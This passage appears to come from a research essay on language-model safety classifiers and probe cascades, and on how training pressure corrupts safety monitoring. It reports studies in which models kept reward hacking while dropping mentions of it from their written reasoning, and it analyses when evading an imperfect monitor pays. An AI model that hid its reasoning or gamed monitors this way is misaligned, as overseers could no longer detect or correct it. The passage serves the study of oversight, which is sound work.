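| Requests rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

These results illustrate why coverage should be tested separately. The simple probe looks acceptable on direct requests but misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. The windowed probe fixes that problem but still misses more than 40% of the requests that another model rewrote as narratives. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

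The windowed probe had a weighted average error of 2.6% across these and other tests, compared with 2.0% for Flash. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the most weight. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google's cascade combines the two. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. It sends only requests with scores in between to Flash.

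Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars are wide enough that many of the differences between systems could be due to chance. In Google's cascade, the probe's result is final when its score is very high or very low, so its confident mistakes are not corrected. In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

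### A verdict that the model doesn't act on

In both cascades, other software reads the scores and decides whether to intervene, while the model writes its response without using the verdict. In Safe Transformer, by contrast, the upper layers take the safety bit as an input, and in a model trained to reason about harm, each word of the response can depend on the written assessment.

The separation makes the cascade's refusals easy to audit, because the log contains the score and the rule that stopped the response. When the model refuses by itself, the log may contain only a low score. A high score followed by a harmful answer is also ambiguous, because a probe's score doesn't show that the model used the information the probe detected. The second-stage classifier reads text, so its score is even weaker evidence of what the chatbot recognised.

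The separation can help security because different detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. As future work, they suggest feeding the classifier's signal directly into token selection. That would make the system more like SafeSwitch, and an auditor would then need an experiment to measure how much each verdict changed the response.

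### When training penalises written reasoning

An overseer can read a model's verdict without changing the model, but training on the verdict can change what it means. The clearest recent evidence comes from a mistake at Google, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

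Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. It reports that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

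If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

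Earlier work at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could detect cheating by the stronger o3-mini, and that it did far better when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Adding this monitor to the training reward improved the model at first, but with heavier training the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

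Both experiments concern shortcuts, which are only partly comparable to harm judgments. A shortcut earns reward because it passes the task's tests, so the model has an incentive to keep taking it even after it stops mentioning it. Help with a harmful request earns no reward if the grader recognises the harm. A model that writes "this is harmful" and then refuses would normally score well, so it has no incentive to drop the sentence.

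The risk is greatest for self-jailbreaks. If developers penalise such traces, the model can avoid the penalty by refusing, as the developers want, or by no longer writing that the request is harmful. In the second case, harm that the model recognised would appear in the auditor's log as missed, and the developers might try to improve a judgment that was already correct.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward reduces this risk but may not remove it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If a violation gains G in reward, the monitor detects it with probability d, and the penalty is C, the violation pays whenever

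G > d × C.

With G = 1 and C = 5, for example, it has a net expected benefit if the monitor detects fewer than one violation in five. Baum argues that the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. For harm judgments, this could mean that training reinforces arguments for treating a request as benign whenever those arguments lead to an answer the grader scores highly. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens.

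Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to an account of their results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can do more without writing could presumably also judge a request without writing the judgment down.

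### Would a token or a bit be safer?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same pressure corrupts a refusal token, a safety bit or an auxiliary head. The answer probably depends on what the training rewards.

The published versions mostly learn from labels. Each training request has a correct verdict, and a wrong one increases the loss whether or not the model then helps, so training doesn't reward hiding a judgment. The more likely failure is that the verdict tracks the wording of the training data, as Wang and colleagues found in probes.

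As an invented example, suppose a disguised request is harmful but the grader that scores answers doesn't notice, so a helpful answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. One reward scheme subtracts 2 only for helping after a "harmful" verdict. A second scheme also subtracts 2 for a wrong verdict.

| Verdict and response | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful", then refuses | 0 | 0 |
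| "Harmful", then helps | −1 | −1 |
| "Harmless", then helps | 1 | −1 |

The first scheme rewards a false verdict of "harmless". The second gives the highest reward to a correct verdict with a refusal, but only if the label for the verdict comes from a person or system that noticed the harm. If the same grader supplies the label, the false verdict again earns a reward of 1.

A one-word verdict also gives an auditor less evidence than a long reasoning trace, which may contain inconsistencies or signs of an omitted step. If the model labels a harmful request as safe, the auditor can't tell from the label alone whether the model missed the harm or learned that this answer is rewarded.

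Harm verdicts based on a model's hidden states can also become unreliable when training changes those states. PreSafe changes them deliberately, to make refusal easier to predict. If developers instead penalised the model for high harm scores from a fixed probe, it could learn to lower the scores by no longer representing harm where the probe measures it, while still helping with harmful requests. ShieldHead and the probes deployed at Anthropic and Google avoid this direct pressure because training them does not change the model's weights. They would lose some of that protection if developers later used their scores as a reward when training the model.

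Developers could guard against this by keeping a second probe out of training. If the trained verdict showed less and less harm while the second probe's scores on the same requests stayed the same, that would suggest the model had learned to satisfy the verdict. Developers would need to check the second probe regularly against human labels, since ordinary training can also change the hidden states it reads.
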